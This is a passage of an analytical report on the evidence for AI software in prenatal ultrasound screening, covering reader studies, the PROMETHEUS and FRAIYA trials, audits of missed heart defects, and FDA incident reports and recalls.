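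A sensible physician might flag the heart as abnormal in the test but, in the clinic, judge it normal or look again before deciding. The FDA calls the resulting distortion context bias.

The best evidence that experts behave this way comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital practice over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms read there showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, they missed 12%. They also wrongly flagged 27% of the cancer-free mammograms, compared with 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

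The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the second was an experiment. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports a laboratory study in which five readers, deciding freely, recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases. The norm for a first screening in Australia is about 10%. The researchers suggest that the readers may have expected more abnormalities than usual and knew that no real patient would have to return. The readers also lacked the clinical histories and earlier images they normally consult.

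In Evans's study, the false alarm rate rose by only seven percentage points, so expectation alone is unlikely to explain why BrightHeart's readers wrongly flagged 24% of normal examinations. The normal cases may have been unusually difficult, and readers of stored clips cannot ask for another view when unsure.

The change in behaviour also affects sensitivity. BrightHeart's readers recognised 78% of abnormal examinations without help, whereas routine British screening detects about half of the heart defects that later need surgery in infancy. The readers knew they were looking for heart findings and had all the necessary views.

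The rise in AUC is more trustworthy than the changes in sensitivity and specificity, because a reader can start calling more scans abnormal without the AUC changing. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research in which the share of abnormal cases made no difference to the AUC, but the FDA warns that context bias can distort the AUC too. Even so, this bias is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.825 to 0.974, since the readers faced the same enriched set both times.

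The software flags healthy fetuses at the same rate however rare defects are. In BrightHeart's standalone test, its specificity was between 0.963 and 0.977, depending on how inconclusive results were counted. At those rates it would raise about 230 to 370 false alarms per 10,000 healthy fetuses, compared with about 20 wrong diagnoses of any anomaly on Cochrane's figures. A clinic that referred every flagged fetus could therefore see more false alarms than before, even though readers in the study had far fewer with the software. The actual number would depend largely on how many flags physicians dismissed after a second look, and measuring that requires data from clinics. *Impact of AI Support on Completion of Fetal Cardiac Screening* (Lam‐Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues, 2026) reports that one American centre has begun to collect such data.

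### BioticsAI and the missing reader study

These results are not evidence for BioticsAI's software, because it does not flag abnormal findings, and its FDA summary reports no reader study. The software's completeness check could still help with some anomalies missed because of poor image quality, which may be a more common cause than misinterpretation. In its report on Sonio's announcement, Contemporary OB/GYN attributes 49% of missed cases to poor image quality and 31% to misinterpretation. If that is right, flagging software would mainly help with the misinterpreted cases, which are the smaller share. BioticsAI's software could help when a poor image hides an expected structure, but not when the structure is visible and too unclear to judge.

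BioticsAI could test part of this with stored images. Researchers could take complete examinations, remove one or two views from some of them, and ask sonographers what is missing, with and without the software. They could then measure how many gaps the sonographers noticed, how often a false green misled them and how long they took. Researchers would need to study live scans to find out whether an operator who notices a gap then obtains a good image.

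## Randomised trials of AI during the scan

Before the PROMETHEUS trial, researchers had rarely tested AI during live fetal scans. In their 2024 preprint, Day and colleagues report finding 33 relevant studies of software for finding planes or measuring the fetus in a search of ten years of literature. Only one study involved live testing with feedback to the sonographer, and it was not randomised and included no abnormal fetuses.

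### How PROMETHEUS worked

The trial ran at St Thomas' Hospital in London from November 2022 to August 2023. On each study day the researchers invited up to three pregnant women, normally one whose fetus had congenital heart disease (CHD) and two whose fetuses had normal hearts. Two sonographers scanned every woman, and one of the two was randomly assigned to use the AI, so each fetus had one AI-assisted scan and one standard scan. The trial included 78 women, 26 of them carrying a fetus with CHD, and 58 sonographers, 29 for each method. The sonographers did not know which fetuses had a defect or that the trial was about the heart.

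The AI ran on a computer attached to a GE ultrasound machine and analysed the live video. It saved images of 13 standard planes and measured the circumference and width of the head, the circumference of the abdomen and the length of the femur. It did not diagnose anything. A tablet beside the machine showed a progress bar for each plane, so the sonographer could see which views were still missing. This resembled BioticsAI's completeness check, but the tool's 13 planes included three views of the heart's outflow tracts and vessels that BioticsAI's 13 lack.

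In the standard scan, the sonographer saved one image of each plane by hand and took each measurement three times. Both methods had a 30-minute limit and followed a shortened protocol that left out the placenta, the amniotic fluid and colour Doppler imaging of blood flow. Sonographers had 15 minutes of training on the day.

### Heart defects found and missed

Day and colleagues counted a heart defect as detected if the sonographer reported at least one heart view as abnormal or not seen, and referred the woman to a specialist. They therefore counted a defect as missed if the sonographer could not see the heart well and asked for a repeat scan in the ordinary department, even though in practice the repeat scan might have revealed it.

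| | AI-assisted scan | Standard scan | Difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for CHD | 80.8% (21 of 26) | 76.9% (20 of 26) | 3.8 points (−18.9 to 26.6) |
| Specificity for CHD | 100% (52 of 52) | 92.3% (48 of 52) | 7.7 points (−0.6 to 16.0) |
| Median scan time | 11.4 min | 19.7 min | Mean 9.3 min shorter (7.4 to 11.1) |
| Median reporting time | 3.9 min | 4.0 min | Mean 0.1 min shorter (−0.4 to 0.6) |
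| Median mental load score | 35.2 | 46.5 | Mean 10.0 lower (4.6 to 15.4) |

The intervals are 97.5% for sensitivity and specificity and 95% for the rest.

The difference in sensitivity comes down to a single fetus. The preprint's p value for this comparison, 0.705, also reveals how often the two scans disagreed. The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the fetuses that one method detected and the other missed. If AI-assisted scans alone detected b fetuses and standard scans alone detected c, the test statistic is

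z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The AI-assisted scan found one more defect than the standard scan, and the p value of 0.705 implies that the two sonographers disagreed about seven of the 26 affected fetuses. Four defects were therefore found only in the AI-assisted scan and three only in the standard scan, which hardly favours either method. Both scans found the same 17 other defects, and neither found the remaining two.

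The difference in specificity between the two methods comes from only four fetuses and is not statistically significant. The preprint reported it as significant (p = 0.046), but used a version of McNemar's test that is unreliable for such small numbers. If the methods were equally specific, the chance that all four false alarms would come from the same method is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The journal article dropped the claim of significance, and its confidence interval includes zero.

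The article's abstract gives a sensitivity of 88.9% with AI and 81.5% without for all malformations, not just heart defects. Two of the fetuses had a malformation outside the heart, one a swollen kidney and the other a clubfoot. One of the two also had CHD, so including these malformations raised the number of affected fetuses from 26 to 27. Sonographers found both malformations with and without AI.

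The number of affected fetuses detected with AI nevertheless rose by three, from 21 to 24. Sonographers using the AI also suspected four malformations that did not exist, including a cleft lip, and three of these false suspicions were about fetuses with CHD. It seems that the sonographer missed the heart defect in at least one fetus, which still counted as detected because of a false suspicion about another part of the body. These errors also weaken the case that AI improves specificity, since the AI-assisted scans produced four false suspicions outside the heart and the standard scans produced four false alarms about the heart.

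### The 25-point margin

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (2022), the trial's entry in a public registry, states the hypothesis that AI assistance would raise the detection rate. The published analysis instead tests for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. For sensitivity, the margin was 25 percentage points.

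The AI-assisted scan passed this test because the lower end of the confidence interval, −18.9 points, is above −25. But a margin this wide would allow a serious loss. If 50 in 10,000 fetuses have a major heart defect, a 25-point fall in sensitivity means 12 or 13 more missed defects. The trial's interval is compatible with anything from about nine more missed defects to 13 more detected ones.

The researchers could hardly have done better with only 26 affected fetuses. If the true gain is 3.8 points and the two scans disagree as often as they did here, a trial would need about 1,400 fetuses with CHD to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Day and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed smaller differences that matter clinically, and they advise caution. Yet they conclude in the abstract that the AI saves time "without a reduction in diagnostic performance", and King's College London's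 *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in the womb more quickly* (2025) repeats this claim without mentioning the margin. A more accurate conclusion would be that the trial did not detect a reduction and could have detected only a large one.

The choice of participants also limits how far the result applies to routine screening. All the heart defects were already known, and in 24 of the 26 cases the woman had come to the specialist clinic because of suspected CHD. The trial therefore included few, if any, of the defects that routine scans miss, which are the most important ones for a new tool to find. The fetuses were about 25 weeks old on average, while British screening takes place at around 20 weeks, when the heart is smaller.

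Day and colleagues also note that the sonographers had volunteered, knew that a malformation might be present and scanned no more than three women each, so they may have been more careful than usual. Another limitation is that everyone used the same model of ultrasound machine at one hospital. These conditions applied to both methods and should not have favoured either, but they may explain why the standard scans detected 77% of the defects, compared with about half in routine British practice.

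The preprint discloses that nine of the researchers, including Day, co-founded and own shares in Fraiya, a company set up to sell the tool.

### Where the time went

The saving in scan time is the trial's strongest result. Day and colleagues put it at 42% of the standard scan, and even the lower end of the confidence interval is a saving of more than seven minutes.

In an earlier pilot, *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan* (Matthew, Skelton and Day, 2021), a previous version of the tool was used on 23 women and saved 7.62 minutes per scan. According to Day and colleagues, the time saved corresponded to the periods in a standard scan when the screen is frozen while the sonographer saves an image or places measurement markers. Software that does both from live video removes most of these pauses.

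Clinics might save less time than sonographers did in the trial, where the standard scan required three attempts at each measurement. Day and colleagues note that many sonographers measure only once. The percentage of time saved would also be smaller in a full examination, because the AI would not speed up the parts that the shortened protocol left out.

Sonographers using the AI also reported less mental effort. Their scores fell on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales that include time pressure, effort and frustration. Day and colleagues compare the drop to moving from the 50th to the 25th centile of published scores from many fields. On a separate nine-point rating, the median was 5 with AI and 6 without. The sonographers knew which method they were using, so enthusiasm for a new tool could have influenced their answers, though it could less easily have shortened the scans by nine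 minutes.

The researchers had expected less mental effort to improve detection. That remains plausible, but the trial was too small to test it. A shorter scan could reduce detection if the sonographer spends less time looking at the heart. Clinics could guard against this by using the time saved to re-examine difficult areas.

### The quality of the saved images

After the trial, two fetal medicine specialists, who did not know which method had produced each saved image, judged whether it was good enough to assess the conditions that British screening looks for in that plane. The table gives the share of images they accepted for seven of the 13 planes. The last column shows the results when the researchers later applied a new model, trained to judge image quality, to the frames saved during the same scans.

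| Plane | Standard scan | AI during the trial | AI with later quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chamber view of the heart | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Left outflow tract | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Three-vessel and trachea view | 74% | 51% | 65% |
| Transventricular plane of the brain | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Kidneys | 81% | 51% | 57% |
| Lengthwise spine | 79% | 42% | 39% |
| Femur | 90% | 87% | 94% |

During the trial, AI-assisted images were accepted less often than standard images in all 13 planes, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The tool often saved several hundred frames of a plane, then chose nine to show the sonographer. It ranked them by features such as sharpness and magnification, which are poor substitutes for an expert's judgement. The later model removed much of the difference, so there must often have been good frames that the sonographer was not shown. However,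 the standard images were still significantly better for five planes, including the left outflow tract and the lengthwise spine.

Poor saved images may not have harmed detection in the trial, because the sonographers could base their diagnosis on what they saw live. Saved images matter more to American physicians who read scans remotely, so anyone introducing such a tool in an American clinic would need to test them separately from the live diagnosis.

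BioticsAI's software does not carry this risk, because the operator still chooses which images to save. The AI in the British studies saved time by removing pauses, which BioticsAI's software does not do.

### BioticsAI's eight minutes

Iraola Iribarren reported, without citing a study, the developers' claim that BioticsAI's software saves eight minutes of documentation per patient. That is close to the 7.62 minutes saved in the pilot and the 8.3-minute difference between median scan times in PROMETHEUS. But those savings were in scanning time, and came from a different tool that worked on live video.

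BioticsAI's claimed time saving is best compared with reporting times in the trials. In PROMETHEUS, sonographers took a median of four minutes to report a standard scan, so even eliminating that work would have saved only half the time BioticsAI claims. The AI made almost no difference to reporting time, and the confidence interval rules out an average saving of much more than half a minute. Reporting also took just as long with AI in the pilot, although the tool produced the report automatically.

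One reason may be that checking the software's results takes time. In PROMETHEUS, the reporting time for the AI-assisted scan included reviewing the images on the tablet, which may have cancelled out any time the sonographer saved in completing the form. BioticsAI's users also have to check the software's results.

BioticsAI's claim of saving eight minutes could still be true in some American clinics. The sonographers in PROMETHEUS completed a web form designed for the study after a shortened scan, and a full American report may take much longer. In the interview with Cure, Bustami said a manual report takes up to 15 minutes. Cutting that to seven would give the claimed saving, but only for clinics near the top of that range.

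BioticsAI may have data of its own. *BioticsAI wants to improve prenatal ultrasound scans with AI*, Best of AI's summary of an early news report, mentions pilot programmes and clinical studies with eight institutions but gives no results. Palmer-Derrien (2025), in *AI-powered ultrasound*, quotes Bustami on saving physicians time, without a figure. If reporting times vary by a few minutes from patient to patient, BioticsAI could demonstrate an eight-minute saving by timing a few dozen reports with the software and a few dozen without it. Until it publishes such a comparison, clinics have little reason to count on that saving.

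### FRAIYA, a larger trial in routine screening

The group behind PROMETHEUS is now running a much larger trial, FRAIYA, with women attending their routine mid-pregnancy scan. According to ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), the group plans to enrol 9,566 participants at hospitals in London, Liverpool and Kent. Recruitment began on 8 April 2026. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public body, is funding the trial, and Reza Razavi, a co-founder of Fraiya, leads it.

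Each woman has one scan, and a tablet app randomly assigns her to have it with or without AI. The two primary outcomes are scan duration and the detection rate for congenital anomalies. To identify missed anomalies, the researchers will compare the scan results with specialists' findings and with diagnoses after birth, which they will collect partly by calling the parents when the baby is six weeks old.

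This design avoids the main weakness of PROMETHEUS, because nobody knows in advance which fetuses are affected. The trial excludes twin pregnancies, high-risk pregnancies and women whose fetuses have a confirmed anomaly, so anomalies will appear at roughly the rate sonographers encounter in everyday screening.

Results may come later than the registered dates imply. The registry lists 5 April 2027 as the last day of recruitment and 30 June 2027 as the end of the study, but each woman takes part for 26 weeks. The last women recruited would finish around October 2027, when their babies are six weeks old, so the researchers will have to postpone the end date or stop recruiting by about the end of 2026.

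### How large a gain could FRAIYA detect?

A trial of nearly 10,000 women sounds large, but only the affected fetuses contribute to the detection rate. The registry does not give the assumptions behind the target, so the calculation here uses a prevalence of 2%, slightly above the 1.8% implied by Cochrane's figures. Each group would have 4,783 women, and

0.02 × 4,783 ≈ 96

of them would be carrying an affected fetus. If standard scans detect half of all anomalies, they would find about 48 of the 96.

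For a rise in detection from p₁ to p₂, the number of affected fetuses each group needs is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. For a rise from 50% to 70%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90,

which is just within FRAIYA's reach. Smaller gains require far more women.

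| True detection rate with AI | Affected fetuses needed per group | Women needed in total | FRAIYA's chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,562 | about 156,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 385 | about 38,500 | 29% |
| 65% | 167 | about 16,700 | 57% |
| 70% | 91 | about 9,100 | 82% |

A gain from 50% to 60% would be valuable because it would mean finding about 20 more anomalies in every 10,000 pregnancies, but FRAIYA would probably not detect it. A result that is not statistically significant would therefore not rule out a benefit from the AI. The chances of detecting a gain could be somewhat lower than the table shows if earlier tests have left many fewer affected fetuses in the trial or if the researchers cannot reach some parents after the birth.

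A difference in scan time is much easier to detect because every woman contributes data. If times vary about as much as they did in PROMETHEUS, FRAIYA could detect an average difference of less than half a minute.

A trial to show that BioticsAI's software helps clinicians find more malformations would likewise need tens of thousands of patients, unless the effect were very large. The company could test the function that the FDA cleared with far fewer, because incomplete scans are much more common than malformations. Bustami told Cure that a third of American patients receive incomplete scans. If he is right, and the software reduced that share to a quarter, a randomised trial would need about 460 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

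### The second review

Women in FRAIYA's AI group have an AI-assisted scan and a second review, in which a tool called FraiyaDetect helps an expert look for anomalies in the recorded scan. If this group has a higher detection rate, the cause could be the automatic saving of planes, the second review, or both.

The review alone would probably have a large effect. Day and colleagues asked five heart specialists to review video clips that the AI had extracted from 48 recorded PROMETHEUS scans. The standard scans had detected 79% of the heart defects. Adding the specialists' verdicts, with uncertain cases counted as normal, raised sensitivity to 97.5%. The extra detections came from the specialists' second look at the heart, for which the AI only supplied the clips.

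The review also increased false alarms, lowering specificity from 92% to 77%. Half of the fetuses in that study had CHD, so context bias may explain part of the fall, but even a much smaller fall would matter in routine screening. In June 2026, the FRAIYA researchers added referrals, repeat scans and the positive predictive value of referral to the trial's outcomes. These should show how many women the extra false alarms affect.

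A second review also uses some of the time the AI saves. Specialists took a median of 3.75 minutes to review each set of clips, while sonographers in PROMETHEUS saved about nine minutes per scan. Most clinics would still save time overall, but specialists' time is scarcer and more expensive than sonographers'.

A third group, with AI-assisted scans but no second review, would have separated the two effects. The researchers may be able to partly separate them by recording what each sonographer concluded before the review and comparing those conclusions with those from the standard scans. However, a sonographer who knows that an expert will check the recording may scan differently from one who has the final word. The scan-time results do not have this problem, because the review takes place after the scan.

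## Observational studies and incident reports

FRAIYA will not produce results before 2027. Until then, evidence on how such software performs in ordinary clinics has to come from audits of missed defects, before-and-after comparisons and complaints to the FDA.

### Why sonographers miss heart defects

*Evaluation of a novel fetal echocardiography training programme* reports that about 90% of pregnancies affected by CHD have no risk factor that would justify a specialist heart scan. Most of these fetuses therefore depend on the routine anomaly scan. A completeness check can help them only if sonographers miss defects because the saved images lack a view or structure.

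The most detailed evidence on this is *Why are congenital heart defects being missed?* (van Nisselrooij, Teunissen and colleagues, 2020), an audit of severe heart defects in the north-west of the Netherlands. It covered 114 babies born in 2015 and 2016 who had no other malformation and needed heart surgery or a catheter procedure in their first year. The mid-pregnancy scan detected 56 of the defects and missed 58.

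The researchers retrieved the saved images for 92 of the scans. Two experts, who did not know which defects the sonographers had found, scored each of four heart views from 0 to 5 for technical quality. A total of at least 12 out of 20 counted as adequate. The researchers then sorted the 45 missed defects that had saved images by why they were missed.

| Defect | Missed, with images | Poor images, defect not visible | Visible but not recognised | Not visible in adequate images |
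|---|---|---|---|---|
| All severe heart defects | 45 | 22 (49%) | 14 (31%) | 9 (20%) |
| Hole between the ventricles | 13 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Narrowed aorta (coarctation) | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Tetralogy of Fallot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Transposition of the great arteries | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first two percentages match those Contemporary OB/GYN quoted in its report on Sonio Suspect. They apply to severe heart defects in one Dutch region, and missed defects of the brain, kidneys or limbs may have other causes.

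Why a defect is missed depends heavily on the defect. Coarctation often shows only as a slight difference in size between the two sides of the heart or between the great vessels. In seven of the nine missed cases, the signs were in the saved images, so a check for missing views would not have helped. Holes between the ventricles were mostly missed because the images were poor.

Sonographers missed only three of the 19 cases of transposition. In one of the three, the three-vessel view showed only two vessels, which is typical of the defect. Software that checked for the pulmonary artery in that view might have prompted a second look. BioticsAI's software might instead have counted the artery as present because it appeared in another image.

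### How many misses a completeness check could prevent

A view could be captured and still count as a "poor image". A four-chamber view scored two out of five if, for example, it showed both ventricles and the wall between them but cut off the atria and blurred the valves. The better measure for a completeness check is how often a view was missing altogether. At least one of the four views was absent from the saved images in 21 of the 45 missed cases, compared with 10 of 45 detected cases.

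These figures allow a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Of the 31 incomplete scans, sonographers missed the defect in 21; of the 59 complete ones, they missed it in 24:

miss rate, incomplete scans: 21 / 31 ≈ 68%

miss rate, complete scans: 24 / 59 ≈ 41%.

If completing the incomplete scans had lowered their miss rate to that of the complete scans, sonographers would have missed about 13 defects in them instead of 21. Eight more detections among the 90 fetuses would have raised the detection rate from 50% to 59%.

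This estimate could easily be too high. Van Nisselrooij and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether better images led to detection or the other way round, since a sonographer who suspects a defect is likely to take more care over the images. A malformed heart can also make a standard view hard to obtain. In routine quality checks, the sonographers who had missed a defect had inadequate heart images in only 14% of normal scans, compared with 64% of the scans where they missed one. The two figures come from different scoring systems, but the gap is large. A prompt to capture the missing view might have led some of these sonographers to try again and fail, though this could still have helped if they had then referred the woman because they could not see the heart properly.

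The estimate could also be too low, because BioticsAI's software looks for structures as well as views. Several of the Dutch quality criteria concern structures, such as a clearly visible aorta in the three-vessel view, so red marks could also flag some of the inadequate images.

Missing views can often be obtained. In a study of 48 fetuses by Day and colleagues, the sonographers' still images lacked some heart views, but the video clips that the AI collected covered every heart view in every fetus.

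The Dutch audit has other limitations. The researchers needed the mothers' consent to retrieve images, and 51 of the 198 mothers they had identified did not reply. The audit also excluded babies who had died. The experts knew that every heart they examined had a defect, which probably made the visible defects easier to spot, so the share that sonographers "failed to recognise" may be inflated. The audit found no significant effect of maternal weight but could have missed one, since 54% of the women in the missed group were overweight, against 34% in the detected group, and weight was unknown for many of the others.

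A newer Dutch study avoided the problem of hindsight. In *Undetected cases after implementation of first‐trimester anomaly scan in low‐risk population*, Bronsgeest, Lust and colleagues (2025) followed 127,979 pregnancies with a normal result on the early scan. Doctors later diagnosed a structural anomaly in 1,164 of them. Most of these anomalies cannot be detected that early, but 23 were major ones that the early scan should always detect. Two experts reviewed images of those 23 fetuses mixed with images of 19 healthy ones, without knowing which were which.

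A required view was missing in 12 of the 23 missed cases and 4 of the 19 healthy ones. The experts noticed something abnormal in only 6 of the 23 missed cases, and they suspected an anomaly in 2 of the healthy fetuses. In all 5 fetuses that later proved to have hydrops, a build-up of fluid in the body, the required views were present and looked normal, so a completeness check would have correctly passed those scans.

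BioticsAI's software is not cleared for scans this early, so the study is only indirect evidence about it. Still, in both audits, about half of the missed cases had a gap in the images. A fifth or more of the comparison scans also had one, so some of the gaps were unrelated to the misses.

### BrightHeart's software in one clinic

If missing views cause some of the missed diagnoses, adding views to the standard scan should raise detection. HealthDay's *Prenatal detection rates of congenital heart disease increasing over time* (2025) describes an American study of 108,512 infants who had heart surgery at 123 centres between 2006 and 2023. Prenatal detection rose continuously over those years, during which views of the outflow tracts became part of routine screening. Ultrasound machines and training may well have improved too, so the added views may not explain the whole increase.

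The only study of a completeness tool in everyday use has the same weakness. In an abstract in *Poster Session 3*, Lam-Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues compared 1,449 anomaly scans performed in three consecutive phases at a single American centre. In the first phase, sonographers worked without AI. In the second, BrightHeart's software showed them during the scan whether they had recorded the required heart views. In the third, it also flagged the eight findings it associates with severe heart defects.

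| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with complete heart views | 59.5% (54.4–64.3%) | 91.0% (88.5–93.1%), two months after the tool's introduction |
| Scans of normal hearts that the software flagged | 4.8% (3.5–6.5%), flags hidden | 1.5% (0.7–3.3%), flags shown |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The average length of a scan did not change significantly.

The rise in completeness, about one more complete scan for every three patients, is far too large to be due to chance. There was no sign that sonographers needed much longer to achieve it. This is the best evidence so far that a prompt during the scan changes what sonographers record.

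How much the improvement in the before-and-after study matters to patients depends on the definition of "complete". A scan qualified if it contained at least two seconds of video of the four-chamber view and of each outflow tract. It would have failed if the sonographer had looked at both outflow tracts but saved only a still of each. An abstract in *Poster Session 2* (2026) suggests that these criteria are strict. Saphier and Saphier ran the same software on 3,925 past examinations by a single specialist, who had followed AIUM's standard, and only 1,858 (47%) met BrightHeart's criteria. The specialist is very unlikely to have overlooked part of the heart in more than half of all patients. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect sonographers recording longer clips of views they would have examined anyway. Longer clips are useful to a physician who reads the scan later, but they would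 not help the sonographer find more defects.

Because the study was not randomised, other changes between the phases could also account for some or all of the difference. The centre may have given staff extra training when it introduced the software, or asked them to save more video. Sonographers tend to be more careful when they know their completeness is being measured. Patients and staff may also have differed between phases. The abstract reports completeness two months after the software was introduced, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted. A randomised trial could settle most of these questions quickly, since fewer than 50 scans per group would be enough to detect a difference this large.

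The fall in flagged scans is harder to interpret. The lower rate rests on few cases, since its confidence interval corresponds to about six flagged scans in 400. Lam-Rachlin and colleagues suggest that sonographers recorded better images and that clinicians became more confident. Better images would explain the fall, because a slightly tilted view can make one ventricle look too small. But a sonographer who sees a flag on the tablet can also keep recording clips until the flag disappears, which removes a false alarm if the fetus is healthy but could remove a correct flag if it has a subtle defect. The researchers counted flags only in hearts without an abnormality, so their result cannot show whether correct flags were lost this way.

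Nor does a flag mean a referral. The abstract concludes that AI "may reduce unnecessary referrals", but it reports no referral figures.

### Four severe defects among 1,253 scans

The same centre published a second result in an abstract in *Oral Concurrent Session 6* (2026), in which Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues followed the software over seven months and 1,253 cases. Four fetuses had a severe heart defect, including two with transposition, and two more had an abnormality elsewhere that affected the heart. The software flagged all six. Among 1,236 fetuses with normal hearts, it raised no flag in 1,198 (96.9%), although the abstract gives the specificity as 96.7%.

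Detecting all four severe defects is encouraging but weak evidence of high sensitivity. Software with a true sensitivity of only 50% would find all four in about one of 16 such studies, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 40% to 100%. The researchers also relied on clinical reports and available follow-up, so they may not know of defects that doctors discovered only after birth.

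The specificity is much more certain, and it confirms that false alarms outnumber true ones in practice. Setting aside the 11 fetuses with milder heart defects, the software flagged six abnormal hearts and 38 normal ones. The positive predictive value is therefore

6 / (6 + 38) ≈ 14%,

the same as the estimate derived earlier from BrightHeart's reader study. In this clinic, a specialist reviewed every scan in person and could dismiss a flag on the spot. A clinic whose physicians read remotely would find that harder.

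More data may come from Europe. In June 2026, BrightHeart received its CE mark, which allows it to sell the software in the European Union (Pennic, 2026, *BrightHeart Secures European CE Mark for B-Right AI Prenatal Ultrasound Platform*).

The relevant finding for BioticsAI is that BrightHeart's tool cut the share of incomplete scans from 40.5% to 9%, a 78% reduction. If BioticsAI's software did equally well and the estimate from the Dutch audit held, the detection rate for severe heart defects would rise from 50% to about 57%. Both assumptions are generous, partly because BioticsAI's software does not report the outflow tract views individually.

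### Where BioticsAI is in use

In August 2025, four months before the FDA's decision, Palmer-Derrien wrote that BioticsAI was "rolling out in Australian hospitals". The article appeared on the website of Startmate, an Australian start-up accelerator that invests in the companies it supports. It doesn't name any hospitals, say how many patients were involved, or report any results.

The claim is plausible. The FDA has no authority over Australian hospitals, so the company did not have to wait for FDA clearance. Bustami said in the article that Australia was attractive because its hospital networks are more centralised than those in the United States and decide faster on this kind of purchase. But "rolling out" could mean anything from a signed agreement to daily use, and the article does not mention whether Australia's own regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, had authorised the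 software.

There appear to be no published outcome data from Australia, from the eight institutions mentioned in an earlier news report, or from American clinics since the clearance. The company could easily produce some, because each label a clinician overrules records a likely software error. If BioticsAI stores these corrections, it could publish the number of false reds per examination, which its FDA summary omits. An independent expert would have to review a sample of completed scans to count false greens.

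### The complaint about Sonio Detect

In June 2025 the FDA received an incident report about Sonio Detect, the predicate for BioticsAI's software. According to the report, Sonio Detect's algorithm was faulty and "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts", but it included no allegation that any patient was harmed. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, made the incident report widely known. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, told Reuters that the incident report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to take any action.

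The article gives two dates for the complaint, June 2025 in the main text and June 2022 in a caption. The 2025 date must be right, because the FDA did not clear Sonio Detect until July 2023. By June 2025, Sonio had clearance for the second version of the software.

The complaint describes a kind of error that Sonio's tests had already measured. The second version had a specificity of 0.949 for head structures, so it wrongly reported a structure in about one of every 20 test cases where that structure was absent. A clinic that uses the software every day will see wrong labels even if the software works as well as it did in the test. The person who complained may have seen that ordinary rate of error, or a much higher one caused by a bad update or an unusual machine setting. Determining which would require knowing how many images the clinic had processed and how many labels were wrong.

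Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. These counts don't include the number of scans performed, so they can't show how often problems occur. The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot establish who or what was to blame.

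Incident reports about two other devices are also hard to interpret. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The AI may have caused the increase, but the count would also have risen if many more surgeons had started using the system or if publicity had prompted more complaints. TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors, reviewed 16 reports that its devices had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that only one involved a missed abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data. Manufacturers have an interest in reaching such conclusions, and outsiders usually cannot check them.

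Incident reports can also understate a problem, especially with a completeness check. A sonographer who notices a wrong label will usually correct it and carry on. If the software shows a green mark for a view that is missing, a heart defect may go undiscovered until months later, after the birth, when it is found by doctors at another hospital who would have little reason to connect it with the green mark.

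For the same reasons, a lack of complaints about BioticsAI's software would not show that it is safe. Reuters' count also ended two months before the software was cleared, so it could not have included reports from American clinics that bought it afterward.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are firmer evidence than complaints, because the manufacturer or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a study of AI device recalls in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. According to Tuoi Tre News, they linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

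An early recall suggests that testing before sale missed a fault that soon appeared in ordinary use. This is a reasonable worry about BioticsAI's software, which the company tested on images from a single site. However, the number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, so many are too new to have had a late recall. Unless the comparison allowed for this, early recalls would make up a larger share of recalls for AI devices even if those devices were no more prone to faults. An FDA recall also does not always take a product off the market. For software, it can consist of an update or a corrected instruction.

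The figures cover all kinds of AI devices, including ones that guide surgery. They do not show how often image-labeling software needs a recall or whether any patient was harmed.

Reuters also reported that the FDA has fewer people to examine such products. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its specialist units left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The FDA probably reviewed BioticsAI's application during this period. A spokesperson for the US health department said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before. There is no evidence that the cuts affected this decision.

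### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Even accurate software can do harm if clinicians stop checking it. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

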